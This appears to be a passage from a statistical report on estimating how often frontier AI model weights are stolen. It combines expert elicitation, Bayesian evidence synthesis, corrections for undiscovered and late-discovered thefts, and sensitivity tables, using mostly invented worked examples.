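Most of the gain in point forecasts came from combining the experts' whole distributions instead of averaging their medians. Averaging the medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as combining the distributions with equal weights and then taking the median. The ratio rose only to 1.65 when the distributions were combined with performance weights. Averaging percentiles can also produce absurd ranges. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely.

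About three quarters of the 530 experts in these studies failed an accuracy test that only 5% of perfectly calibrated experts should fail. Some may have failed because of the questions they happened to get. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that when test questions share a cause, one surprise can make a good expert wrong on many of them. In simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts. In three real studies, 18 to 21 related questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

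*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compared three methods using three neurology specialists and ten test questions. Cooke's weights gave the most accurate medians. The Sheffield framework did best on the two scores that measure the whole distribution, although its experts had the advantage of a second look at the questions in the group session.

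Cooke's method gave one of the three specialists no weight. That specialist had done badly on four questions that asked for a number per 100,000 people instead of a percentage. Without those four questions, the specialist would have received the largest weight, 45%. A panel on the theft of model weights could make the same mistake if its scoring confused unfamiliarity with a unit with ignorance of espionage.

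The evidence for IDEA comes from experts' predictions of future events. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people in eight groups to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and starfish density. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and discussion improved both. Routine monitoring supplied the answers fairly soon, but a panel estimating undiscovered thefts might never learn how well it did, because nobody monitors those.

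### Nine models of attacks that use AI

Two papers from December 2025 use expert elicitation to estimate the harm that cyberattackers could do with AI's help. They don't estimate how often anyone steals from AI developers, but their method could be adapted to do so, and they show what the method requires.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model splits an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The steps form a Bayesian network, in which each quantity's probability depends on the quantities that feed into it. As on the ladder of outcomes, experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds if the one before it did, and the model multiplies these chances.

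The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on only one of the nine models, which covered ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert made 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. After a discussion led by people with strong forecasting records, the experts made all their estimates again. For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts.

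The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI became more capable. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should arguably have given wider ranges, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was only a third of the baseline for attackers without it.

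On average, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans', but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human estimates of AI's effect on total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated ones. In the espionage model, which uses only simulated experts, the AI of late 2025 made the most capable spies less harmful. Murray and colleagues attribute this result partly to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the starting estimates had. They advise against basing decisions on any of the exact numbers.

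To combine the answers, the researchers repeatedly picked an expert at random and drew every quantity from that person's distributions. Keeping one person's answers together avoids the mistake, described earlier for the ladder, of using an average chance at every rung. If one expert gives each of three steps a 50% chance and another gives each 10%, their chances for the whole attack average 6.3%. Averaging each step first would give 2.7%.

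Organisers who ask experts to check existing estimates also risk influencing their answers. In the companion paper on method, Murray and colleagues tested for this influence by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and one model.

### Published judgements on stolen weights

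*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives the most detailed public predictions about theft from AI developers. It accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and drew on two small polls of people at AI security workshops.

| Judgement | Event and time span | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 of 27 people agreed, 4 were neutral and 2 disagreed (November 2024) | A state "will most likely steal" frontier weights from a US company before 2030 | Open, with no publicly confirmed theft |
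| 46.9% chance, from ten people (January 2025) | If a state steals US frontier weights in 2027, the US government finds out in under a month | Not yet testable |
| Part of the scenario, with no probability (April 2025) | China steals the most advanced US model in early 2027 | Not yet due |

The 78% in the first row is the share of respondents who agreed with the statement, not the probability of a theft. If "most likely" means a probability above 50%, each person who agreed expected at least 0.135 thefts a year across all US companies, which is a 13% chance of at least one theft in a given year. Dividing that rate equally among five developers gives 0.027 thefts per firm-year, which is between the posterior averages of 0.014 and 0.067 for the two analysts with informative priors.

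No theft has become public in the two years since the poll, but this is only weak evidence against it. At 0.135 thefts a year, the chance of hearing of none in that time would be 76%, even if every theft became public at once. But the respondents had chosen to attend an AI security workshop, so they may have been more worried than security specialists in general.

The 46.9% is a rare published estimate of how quickly someone would detect a theft of weights. It looks optimistic, because if detection delays are exponential with Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage cases, only about 16% of intrusions would be detected within 30 days. Dean raised the figure further, reasoning that the government would be watching AI developers closely by 2027.

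Dean also redefined RAND's security levels so that a developer at level 3 has a 95% chance of withstanding an attempt by a major criminal group to steal its weights within two months. Four independent attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, would give a 19% annual probability of at least one theft. The forecast put the leading US developer at about level 3 in December 2026. The *Financial Times* similarly reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, though RAND's own definition may differ from Dean's.

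### Turning an answer into a prior

Suppose an expert gives a median of 5% for one developer's annual probability of theft and a 95th percentile of 30%. To use this with the gamma–Poisson update from earlier, the analyst first converts both to rates:

median rate = −ln(1 − 0.05) = 0.051

95th percentile = −ln(1 − 0.30) = 0.357

The second is 6.95 times the first. In a gamma distribution, that ratio depends only on the shape parameter a, and solving numerically gives a = 0.59. Matching the median then gives b = 6.0. The expert's opinion is therefore equivalent to observing 0.59 thefts in six firm-years.

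The analyst should now tell the expert that the curve implies a 5% chance that the true rate is below one theft in about 1,200 firm-years, and that a first confirmed theft would multiply the average rate by 2.7. If either implication seems wrong to the expert, the answers or the gamma shape needs to change.

The table updates the prior on the five developers' clean record. The last column assumes that only one theft in five ever becomes known, so the 20 firm-years count as four.

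| | Before the record | All thefts become known | One in five becomes known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median annual probability | 5.0% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 95th percentile | 30% | 7.9% | 19% |
| Average rate per firm-year | 0.099 | 0.023 | 0.059 |
| Chance of theft next year, one developer | 8.7% | 2.2% | 5.5% |

If all thefts become known, the record cuts the average rate by a factor of more than four. The updated average is close to the 2.4% from the Jeffreys prior, because the expert's opinion is worth only six firm-years of data and the record contains 20. A more confident expert's estimate would change much less. With the same 5% median but a 95th percentile of 10%, the prior is Gamma(4.3, 78), and the median falls only to 4.0%. The width of an expert's range can therefore matter as much as the median, and the width is the part that experts tend to get wrong.

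This update is valid only if the expert's answer did not already take the clean record into account. Anyone asked in December 2026 about real developers knows that there has been no confirmed theft of frontier weights. If that knowledge contributed to the expert's answer of 5%, updating on the record would count the same evidence twice, and the estimate should stay at 5%. Asking about things on which the record provides little evidence, such as how many attempts a developer faces and how often test teams succeed, can reduce the problem.

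### What a panel on weight theft would be up against

Cooke's method would have few good test questions. No past theft of frontier weights can supply the answer to one, so the questions would have to cover neighbouring subjects, such as the median dwell time in Mandiant's next report. An expert could answer those well while knowing nothing about elite intelligence services. Asking for the same statistic in several years or countries adds less than it seems to, because the questions are correlated. Calleo calculates that if every pair of test questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is worth at most about 15 independent questions.

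Agreement among experts can be misleading too, because many of them will have read the same RAND study and Google reports. Williams and colleagues cite a review in which 93% of elicitation studies had correlations of 0.67 or more between experts' errors. At a correlation of 0.67, averaging nine experts is only as good as averaging 1.4 independent ones, and adding more experts can never raise that equivalent number above 1.5. An equal-weight mixture at least doesn't become narrower just because like-minded people join the panel.

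Secret information is harder to deal with. Suppose eight experts put the annual probability at 3%, and a ninth, who has read classified reports, puts it at 40%. Their average is 7%. If the ninth knows of real thefts, 7% is probably far too low, but the ninth can't tell the others why, so discussion can't resolve the disagreement. A separate panel of people with security clearances could examine the evidence together and publish only its probability distribution. Analysts should not update that distribution on the public record, because the panel may know of thefts that are missing from the record.

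Publicity also affects what experts can easily imagine. Soares and colleagues describe availability bias, in which people judge an event's probability by how easily they can recall examples, and anchoring, in which they stay too close to the first number they see. The outsiders who used Anthropic's Mythos are memorable, but they didn't copy its weights. A quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service would leave no example to recall. In the Sheffield framework, experts give their lowest and highest values before the median, partly to weaken anchoring. Members of a panel on weight theft should also answer privately before they see the workshop polls or *AI 2027*'s date for the theft.

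## How can sources with different biases be combined?

Experts who estimate a theft rate usually start from published figures, which vary widely. *Reviewing Estimates of Cybercrime Victimisation and Cyber Risk Likelihood* (Woods and Walter, 2022) compared 48 studies and found annual rates for firms from 0.21% to 57%. The lowest figure is the number of publicly reported incidents divided by the total number of firms, and the highest comes from an insurer's survey.

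Figures that far apart could describe the same firms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms are compromised in a year, 50 of them notice, and two of those cases become public. Dividing public incidents by all firms gives 0.2%. Suppose a survey then goes to all 1,000 firms, and 35 of the 50 that noticed a compromise answer because the subject matters to them. Only 95 of the other 950 answer, and 39 of those report an attack that failed, such as a blocked phishing email. In total, 74 of the 130 respondents, or 57%, report an attack, while the true compromise rate is 10%.

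Most of the survey's error comes from counting unsuccessful attacks and from some firms being more likely to answer than others. Counting only successful attacks would have given 35 out of 130, or 27%. If all firms had also been equally likely to answer, the result would have been 5%. The remaining error comes from firms that never noticed they had been attacked. The sponsor can also bias the result. An insurer that sells cyber cover benefits from a high figure, and it chooses the wording and the firms to ask.

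Averaging 0.2% and 57% gives 29%, nearly three times the true figure. Villner and Bottai (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, explain that biases cancel in an average only if they run in opposite directions and are equal in size after weighting. Here they run in opposite directions, but the survey's error is far larger.

### What each source measures

An analyst can do better by writing down how each source's figure depends on the true rate. In the table, λ is the rate of compromises among the firms a source covers, E is their firm-years, and d is the share of compromises that victims notice.

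| Source | Expected result | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Share saying yes = (rk + f(1 − k)) / (rk + 1 − k) | k = 1 − exp(−dλ), the share of firms that noticed a compromise; r = how many times as likely those firms are to answer; f = share of the others that report one anyway |
| Public incident list | Count = λEds + w | s = share of noticed compromises that become public and reach the list; w = false and duplicate entries |
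| Insurance claims | Count = λEdc | c = share that the policy covers and the firm claims for |
| Incident-response caseload | Count = λEdh | h = share of victims that hire this particular company |
| Securities filings | Count = λEdm | m = share that listed companies judge material and disclose |

In the invented survey, k is 5%, r is 7 and f is 41%, which gives the 57%.

Insurers know exactly how many firms they cover, which gives a sound denominator for an incident rate, but insured firms may not be typical. Firms that expect attacks have more reason to buy insurance, while insurers may refuse firms with the weakest security, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Incident responders confirm that an intrusion happened, but they see only the firms that called them.

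A source can also be biased for one quantity but reliable for another. *A Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Approach to Estimate Disease Prevalence in Hard-To-Reach Populations*, a 2018 study of hepatitis C in New York City, gives the example of a drug treatment clinic. Researchers can't use its patient data to estimate how common drug injection is in the city, but they can use it to estimate how common hepatitis C is among people who inject drugs. Similarly, an incident-response caseload might be a poor guide to how often intrusions happen but a better guide to how they begin.

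### Shares without a denominator

Suppose an incident-response company reports that 17% of its investigations were at high-tech firms. That share would stay the same if compromises doubled in every sector. Estimating the compromise rate also requires the number of investigations and the number of high-tech firms that would have called the company after a compromise. If the company ran 1,000 investigations in a year, 170 were at high-tech firms. The rate is then 17% a year if 1,000 high-tech firms would have called it, and 1.7% if 10,000 would have.

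A sector's share of investigations gives its relative rate, though not its absolute rate, if we also know its share of the firms that would call the company. If high-tech firms make up 10% of those firms and 17% of investigations, they have 1.8 times as many investigations per firm as the rest (17/10 divided by 83/90).

Changes in shares are just as easy to misread. Mandiant reports that espionage groups rose from 8% of the threat clusters it observed in 2024 to 16% in 2025, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. The espionage share would also have doubled if the number of espionage groups had stayed the same and the total had halved.

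Raw counts also need a denominator. Extortion gangs named 572 technology organisations on their leak sites in a year, compared with nine defence organisations, according to CrowdStrike's *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* (2026). There are many more technology companies than defence companies, so the risk per firm could differ far less than the counts do.

### One rate and an equation for each source

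Multiparameter evidence synthesis uses all these equations at once. The analyst lists the basic unknowns, such as the true rate and the share of compromises that become public, and gives each a prior. Each source then contributes a likelihood. If the sources are independent once the unknowns are fixed,

joint posterior ∝ priors × likelihood of source 1 × likelihood of source 2 × …

*Estimation of HIV Burden through Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (De Angelis, Presanis and colleagues, 2014) writes the quantity that a biased source estimates as θ′ = θ + ε, where θ is the quantity wanted and ε is the bias. The analyst expresses any knowledge of the bias's size or direction as a prior on ε.

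In an invented example, developers notice compromises at a rate λ of either 0.2 or 0.8 per firm-year, and either 25% or 100% of those compromises become public. The analyst initially thinks all four combinations are equally likely. A public list shows four compromises in 20 firm-years. The following year, five developers answer an anonymous survey and report five compromises in total. The analyst thinks it equally likely that the answers are accurate or that they double the true number by including minor incidents.

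If λ is 0.2, the survey should produce an average of one report if it is accurate and two if its reports are doubled. The Poisson chances of five reports are then 0.3% and 3.6%, which average 2.0%. If λ is 0.8, the survey should produce an average of four or eight reports, and the chances of five are 15.6% and 9.2%, which average 12.4%.

| Rate λ | Share that become public | Chance of four on the list | Chance of five in the survey | Posterior probability |
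|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 19.5% | 2.0% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 19.5% | 12.4% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0.03% | 12.4% | 0.1% |

The list can't separate the two middle rows, because both predict four public compromises. This is the problem of unidentified detection again, but the survey favours the higher rate by about six to one. It also raises the probability that only a quarter of compromises become public from 52% to 86%, although nobody asked the developers about publicity. Treating the survey as certainly accurate would have put the probability of the higher rate at 98% instead of 85%.

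### Counting undiagnosed HIV

Epidemiologists use this method to estimate how many people have HIV without knowing it, and it has been the UK's official method for estimating HIV prevalence since 2005. Presanis, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Trends in undiagnosed HIV prevalence in England*, divided people aged 15 to 74 by likely route of exposure, ethnicity, gender, age and region. For each group and year they estimated its share of the population (ρ), the share of its members with HIV (π) and the share of those infections that doctors had diagnosed (δ). In a population of N people, the number undiagnosed is then

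N × ρ × π × (1 − δ)

Clinic records covered only people who attended, and some of them refused an HIV test. The researchers assumed that people who refused were more likely to have HIV than people who accepted. A London survey recruited gay and bisexual men at community venues, and these men were probably at higher risk than average. The researchers therefore used the survey only to compare the level of infection in men who had attended a clinic with the level in men who had not, and didn't use its overall level.

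The estimated number of undiagnosed HIV infections fell from 11,600 in 2013 (95% interval 8,300 to 17,700) to 5,900 in 2019 (4,400 to 8,700). Over the same period, the number of people living with diagnosed HIV rose by about a fifth, so counting only known cases would have made the problem appear to be getting worse.

This worked partly because some of the surveys tested people for HIV whether or not they already had a diagnosis. Nobody yet has an equivalent for stolen model weights. The closest equivalent would be the random forensic searches described earlier.

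When researchers know the direction of a source's bias but not its size, they can use the source as a limit on the true value. Conti, Presanis and colleagues (2011), in *Modeling of the HIV infection epidemic in the Netherlands*, combined 194 items of data to estimate 147 unknowns, and used some biased sources only as limits. Blood donors, for example, are at especially low risk of HIV, so their infection rate served as a lower bound for the wider low-risk population. Similarly, a public incident list can give a lower bound on how often AI developers are compromised, once the analyst has removed false and duplicate entries.

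### Adjusting and discounting evidence

A full synthesis takes work, and a simpler method adjusts each published estimate before averaging. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, separate a lack of rigour, meaning that a study measures its own target badly, from a lack of relevance, meaning that its target differs from the question at hand. Experts estimate the size of each bias and how unsure they are about it. Then

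adjusted estimate = reported estimate − expected bias

variance = sampling variance + variance of the bias

and each study gets a weight of 1/variance. The table applies this to two invented studies, working with the logarithm of the rate so that a bias multiplies the rate.

| | Survey | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reported rate per firm-year | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Sampling error (log scale) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
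| Expected bias | Three times too high | Half the true rate |
| Uncertainty about the bias (log scale) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Adjusted rate | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Weight before adjustment | 80% | 20% |
| Weight after adjustment | 32% | 68% |

Without adjustment, the combined rate is 0.20 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.28). With adjustment, it is 0.09 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.19). The survey dominated the unadjusted average because its sample was large, but a large sample doesn't reduce bias.

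Turner and colleagues tested the method on studies of a treatment for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood. Adjustment moved the combined estimate by about 10% and almost tripled its variance, which made the interval about 1.7 times as wide. The main problem with the original analysis was therefore that its interval was too narrow.

A cruder approach is to weight studies by type. Villner and Bottai describe one scheme that gives randomised trials a weight of 1, registry studies 0.5 and case series 0.2. Turner and colleagues object that quality scores don't account for the direction of a bias. In the example above, halving the survey's weight would still leave its rate three times too high.

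Power priors, which an earlier section used to count each theft from another industry as a tenth of a theft, have the same limitation. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials*, a reanalysis of two cancer trials, explains that power priors raise the likelihood of the outside data to a power between 0 and 1.

An analyst can discount each outside data set by a different amount, as *From priors to performance* (2026) describes. Suppose the analyst considers technology firms the most relevant and uses weights of 0.05 for defence, 0.1 for semiconductors and 0.3 for technology. The illustrative 2, 5 and 8 thefts, each in 100 firm-years, then add up to 3 thefts in 45 firm-years. With the Jeffreys prior and the developers' 20 firm-years without a theft, the average rate is 3.5/65, or 0.054 thefts per firm-year, compared with 0.040 when every sector has a weight of 0.1.

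Letting the data choose the discount works poorly. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proves that with enough data, a learned discount goes to zero if the two data sets differ at all, but does not converge to one even when they match perfectly. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) gives an example of the second problem, in which the model did not fully pool two trials with nearly identical results.

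The five developers' data contain almost no information about which discount to use. Using all three sectors' data, the chance of 20 clean firm-years is 36% with a discount of 0.1 and 37% with a discount of 0.5 or 1, so the discount has to come from judgement.

### Checking for conflict

Before combining sources, an analyst should check whether they are compatible. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues, 2013) estimates the same quantity twice, once from the source in question and once from everything else. The method then repeatedly draws a random value from each posterior and records the share of draws in which the first is larger. The conflict p-value is twice the smaller of that share and its complement, and a low value signals conflict.

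Suppose the analyst in the two-source example had taken both sources at face value. The list gives 0.2 compromises per firm-year and the survey gives 1.0. With Jeffreys priors, the list's rate exceeds the survey's in only 0.8% of draws, so the conflict p-value is 0.016. This is a clear sign that the sources conflict, but it doesn't show whether the list is incomplete or the survey is inflated.

Conflicts between sources can be hard to see in the raw figures. Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues examined 12 sources on HIV among pregnant women in the UK. In one, 12 of 882 women injected drugs, and in another, 10 of 473 women who injected had HIV. Together with a third source on women born outside sub-Saharan Africa, these figures imply that 59% of infections in that group were in women who injected. But the model assumed that all infected injectors carried a particular strain, and only 5 of 31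 infected women in the group had it, so the share could be at most about 16%. The conflict check flagged the two sources on drug injection.

A high p-value is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because sources with very uncertain estimates rarely show conflict with other sources. When the same researchers compared two sets of evidence on the 2009 flu pandemic, they found signs of conflict for children but not for adults, for whom one set gave extremely uncertain estimates. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (Yang, Nott and Presanis, 2025) reports possible conflict involving intensive-care data on a later wave, but the cause could have been the data, the priors or the way the model grouped ages.

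When sources conflict, the analyst can drop one, allow it more error or model its bias. Each choice needs a reason from outside the model, because adding enough bias terms can always make the sources agree.

### Sources with the same blind spot

Every equation in the table of sources contains d, the share of compromises that victims notice. If victims notice only one in ten, surveys, incident lists, claims, caseloads and filings miss the other nine. After correction for their other biases, all five might give 0.1 compromises per firm-year when the true rate is 1. A conflict check would not detect this error, because it compares the sources only with one another. Each additional source would narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

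Only evidence that doesn't depend on the victim noticing the compromise can reveal the error. The leak sites that CrowdStrike counted partly qualify, since the attackers write the entries. But criminals sometimes invent victims, and the sites don't cover espionage.

Sources can also cover the same firm-years. Suppose all five kinds of source show no theft of weights from the five developers in the running example. They all describe the same 20 firm-years, so the rule-of-three bound is 0.15 even if victims notice every theft. An analyst who multiplied the five likelihoods as if they were independent would count those 20 firm-years as 100 and get a bound of 0.03, which is too low.

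## What annual probability results when the corrections are combined?

The estimates so far have mostly applied one correction at a time, but both late discovery and undiscovered thefts could affect a real record. A single formula corrects for both and includes the prior and any known thefts.

### The formula

Let the prior be Gamma(a, b), k the number of known thefts, E the effective exposure after allowing for delays, and q the share of thefts that ever become known. The derivation takes three lines:

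posterior for the rate: λ ~ Gamma(a + k, b + qE)

chance of no theft next year at a given rate: exp(−λ)

average of exp(−λ) over the posterior: [(b + qE) / (b + qE + 1)]^(a + k)

The first line is the earlier gamma–Poisson update with the exposure multiplied by q. The third is a standard integral for the gamma distribution. Subtracting it from 1 gives

annual probability = 1 − [(b + qE) / (b + qE + 1)]^(a + k)

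The 1 in the denominator represents one developer's coming year. It is not multiplied by q because a theft in that year counts whether or not anyone ever discovers it.

With the Jeffreys prior (a = 0.5, b = 0) and 20 firm-years without a known theft, the uncorrected annual probability for one of the five stylised developers is 1 − (20/21)^0.5, or 2.4%. Discovery delays averaging 393 days reduce the exposure to 14.75 firm-years and raise the probability to 3.2%. If only one theft in five ever becomes known, the exposure falls further, to 2.95 firm-years, and the probability rises to 13.6%. Observing five developers for four years then provides about as much evidence as observing one developer for three years with perfect detection. If one theft had become known, with the same exposure, the exponent would be 1.5 instead of 0.5 and the probability would be 35.5%.

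The 13.6% is the mean of a wide distribution, with a median annual probability of 7.4% and a 90% credible interval from 0.07% to 48%. A government concerned about theft from any of the five developers would replace the 1 in the formula with 5, which gives 39% with both corrections and 11% with neither.

### The sensitivity table

The table gives one developer's annual probability of theft. "Long delay" means an average of 393 days. The pooled prior is Gamma(2, 40), based on the invented counts for other industries.

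| Prior | q | No known theft, no delay | No known theft, long delay | One known theft, no delay | One known theft, long delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 1 | 2.4% | 3.2% | 7.1% | 9.4% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 4.7% | 6.2% | 13.3% | 17.4% |
| Jeffreys | 0.2 | 10.6% | 13.6% | 28.4% | 35.5% |
| Pooled | 1 | 3.3% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| Pooled | 0.5 | 3.9% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| Pooled | 0.2 | 4.4% | 4.5% | 6.5% | 6.7% |
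| Pooled, adjusted for q | 0.5 | 6.3% | 6.9% | 9.4% | 10.2% |
| Pooled, adjusted for q | 0.2 | 14.8% | 16.0% | 21.3% | 23.1% |

The pooled prior also needs correcting for undiscovered thefts, because its average of 0.05 thefts per firm-year counts only known thefts in the other industries. If only one in five thefts became known there too, the true average was 0.25 and the prior should be Gamma(2, 8), as in the last two rows. Without this adjustment, the detection probability misleadingly appears to have little effect on the result. An analyst who corrects the developers' record but not the prior gets 4.5% instead of 16.0%.

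The formula also assumes a constant rate, independent thefts and a single q for every attacker. A changing rate is easy to include by giving older years less weight in E, but shared conditions that persist for years are harder to include.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time. The third column leaves the other inputs uncorrected, and the fourth sets them to the long delay and a q of 0.2. Every row except the first uses the Jeffreys prior.

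| Input | Range tried | Other inputs uncorrected | Other inputs corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Gamma(1, 50) to Gamma(2, 10) | 1.4% to 6.3% | 1.9% to 13.8% |
| Detection probability q | 1 to 0.2 | 2.4% to 10.6% | 3.2% to 13.6% |
| Known thefts | 0 to 1 | 2.4% to 7.1% | 13.6% to 35.5% |
| Change in risk | None, or doubled in the fourth year | 2.4% to 3.8% | 13.6% to 21.1% |
| Discovery delay | None to an average of 393 days | 2.4% to 3.2% | 10.6% to 13.6% |

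Varying either the prior or the detection probability, q, across its range changes the estimated annual probability more than fourfold. A first known theft changes it about threefold, and the other two inputs change it much less. Whether the prior or q has the larger effect depends on the ranges chosen. If q could be as low as 5%, the uncorrected 2.4% would become 29%, and q would have a much larger effect than the prior.

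More data of the present kind, meaning further years without a known theft, would help with some of these inputs:

- **Delay.** An average delay of 393 days removes 26% of a four-year record but only about 5% of a 20-year one.
- **Prior.** After 100 clean firm-years, the two informative priors would give 0.7% and 1.8%, a smaller gap than today's 1.4% and 6.3%. But the gap can never fall below twofold while the record stays clean, because one prior contains two imaginary thefts and the other contains one. A few known thefts would close it faster.
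- **Change in risk.** A longer record helps only if the risk stops changing.
- **Detection.** After 100 clean firm-years, the Jeffreys prior would give 0.5% with a q of 1 and 2.4% with a q of 0.2. Both figures are lower than today's, but the ratio between them has grown slightly, from 4.4 to 4.9.

Narrowing the range for q requires a different kind of evidence, such as planted thefts or random forensic searches. For systems that have never failed, Atwood and Vaurio also describe breaking the system into parts whose failures engineers have recorded. The ladder of outcomes does this for theft, although its upper rungs still lack data.

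### The same calculation for ordinary intrusions

The wide cohort of real companies covers 19.3 firm-years. Under the broadest definition, it includes six clear compromises and two arguable ones. The table shows the formula's results for all three definitions.

| Definition | Known events | Jeffreys prior | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior, long delay and q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any access | 6 | 28% | 30% | 86% |
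| Any access | 8 | 35% | 37% | 92% |
| Core IP | 0 | 2.5% | 4.9% | 14% |
| Core IP | 3 | 16% | 18% | 65% |
| Frontier weights | 0 | 2.5% | 4.9% | 14% |

The 28% annual probability for access of any kind rests mainly on observed events. Switching priors changes it by only about two percentage points, and with six events its 90% credible interval runs from 14% to 44%. The 2.5% for frontier weights depends as much on the half a theft assumed in the prior as on the record. Switching priors doubles it, and its interval runs from 0.01% to 9.5%. The figure for core intellectual property depends on how the analyst classifies three disputed cases.

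The last column is speculative even where there are many events, because nobody has measured q for ordinary intrusions either. q is probably higher for these than for thefts by elite spies. The 28% to 35% range is best read as an estimate for compromises that become known.

The count may be too low. Harjas (2026) reports in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that Hacktron, a security startup, broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking control of two employee accounts. The incident table omits this break-in, which counts as a compromise unless OpenAI had permitted such testing. Including it raises the count to between seven and nine, and the Jeffreys estimate to between 32% and 38%.

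### What nuclear regulators ask for

This estimate depends on many judgements that critics could dispute, so the analyst should make it easy for them to find a weak step and replace it. Nuclear engineers have long had to do this with probabilistic risk assessment, which adds up the estimated frequencies of the ways an accident could unfold. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) describes what makes such an assessment good enough to support a regulatory decision. The guide is voluntary and covers reactors cooled by ordinary water. The right-hand column below adapts its main expectations to the theft of model weights.

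| Subject | What the NRC guide expects | Equivalent for weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A stated measure of risk, such as the yearly frequency of accidents that severely damage the reactor core | A written definition of theft, fixed before anyone counts |
| Data | The plant's own history combined with experience elsewhere, with the uncertainty stated | Known events and firm-years, a prior from other industries, and an interval |
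| Sensitivity | Tests of key assumptions, singly and in logical combinations | A table that varies the prior, q and the delay together |
| Documentation | Enough detail for others to reproduce the results, with retrievable sources | A published event list and the full calculation |
| Review | Independent reviewers who have done such work themselves | Outside statisticians and incident responders |
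| Upkeep | Collection of new information, and updates when the plant or the methods change | A new estimate every year and after any known theft |

The assumptions need to be tested together because they reinforce one another. With no known theft and the Jeffreys prior, the long delay alone adds 0.8 percentage points to the annual probability, but it adds three percentage points when q is 0.2.

Under the rules for reviewers, nobody should review work that they or their direct supervisor performed or supervised. Where a plant's layout matters, reviewers walk through it to check that the assessment describes the plant as built. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be checking that logs exist for all the firm-years the analyst claims. A newly developed method needs its own review, and a company can't rely on a method with serious open findings unless the regulator examines it. The corrections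 for delay and detection would count as new methods in this field.

Holders of a US combined licence, which covers both building and running a reactor, are legally required to upgrade their risk assessment every four years. Four years would be too long for AI developers, whose risk may have changed within a single autumn.

Even this mature system has gaps. The NRC uses the frequency of large radioactive releases as a measure for new reactor designs but has never defined it. Instead, the NRC refers applicants to definitions in earlier approved applications. Reactors that don't use ordinary water have much less operating history, and the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026) is still only for trial use.

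A more serious limitation is that the 2020 guide excludes sabotage and other malicious acts from the human failures it models. Unlike a faulty pump, an intruder looks for the weakest point and may change tactics once a developer fixes it. Analysts can borrow the nuclear industry's standards for definitions, documentation and review, but following those standards doesn't validate a model of theft.

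### Checking the estimate against events

Before using the record, the analyst runs a prior predictive check, calculating what records the prior would produce and judging whether they are believable. For 20 firm-years with perfect detection, the pooled prior gives a 44% chance of no thefts and a 5% chance of four or more. Gamma(2, 10) gives an 11% chance of none and an 8% chance of ten or more. An analyst who finds ten known thefts among five developers in four years absurd should choose a different prior or conclude that q is well below 1. The Jeffreys prior cannot be checked this way, because its total weight is infinite and it gives no predictions until the analyst adds data.

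The definition and event list also need a date, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the result. A useful list would give the dates and route of each intrusion and the reason for including or excluding it. If such a list had covered AI developers, a reader who knew about Hacktron could have proposed the missing entry and recalculated the estimate in a minute.

Another test is to apply the method to an industry whose intrusions came to light later. An analyst could choose ten semiconductor firms by their size at the start of 2016, use only reports published by the end of 2020, and forecast how many thefts from 2016 to 2020 would become public by the end of 2025. If no thefts were known by the end of 2020, the Jeffreys prior and the 393-day average would give an 11% chance that at least one would become public.

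Such a test might reveal long delays like the one at NXP, where an intrusion took about six years to become public. If delays were exponential with a mean of 393 days, only about 0.4% would last six years or more. One famous case can't refute that assumption, since people remember it partly because the delay was so long, but several such cases among firms chosen in advance would. The test checks the delay correction and not q, because a theft that nobody had found by 2025 would be missing from both the forecast's target and the final count.

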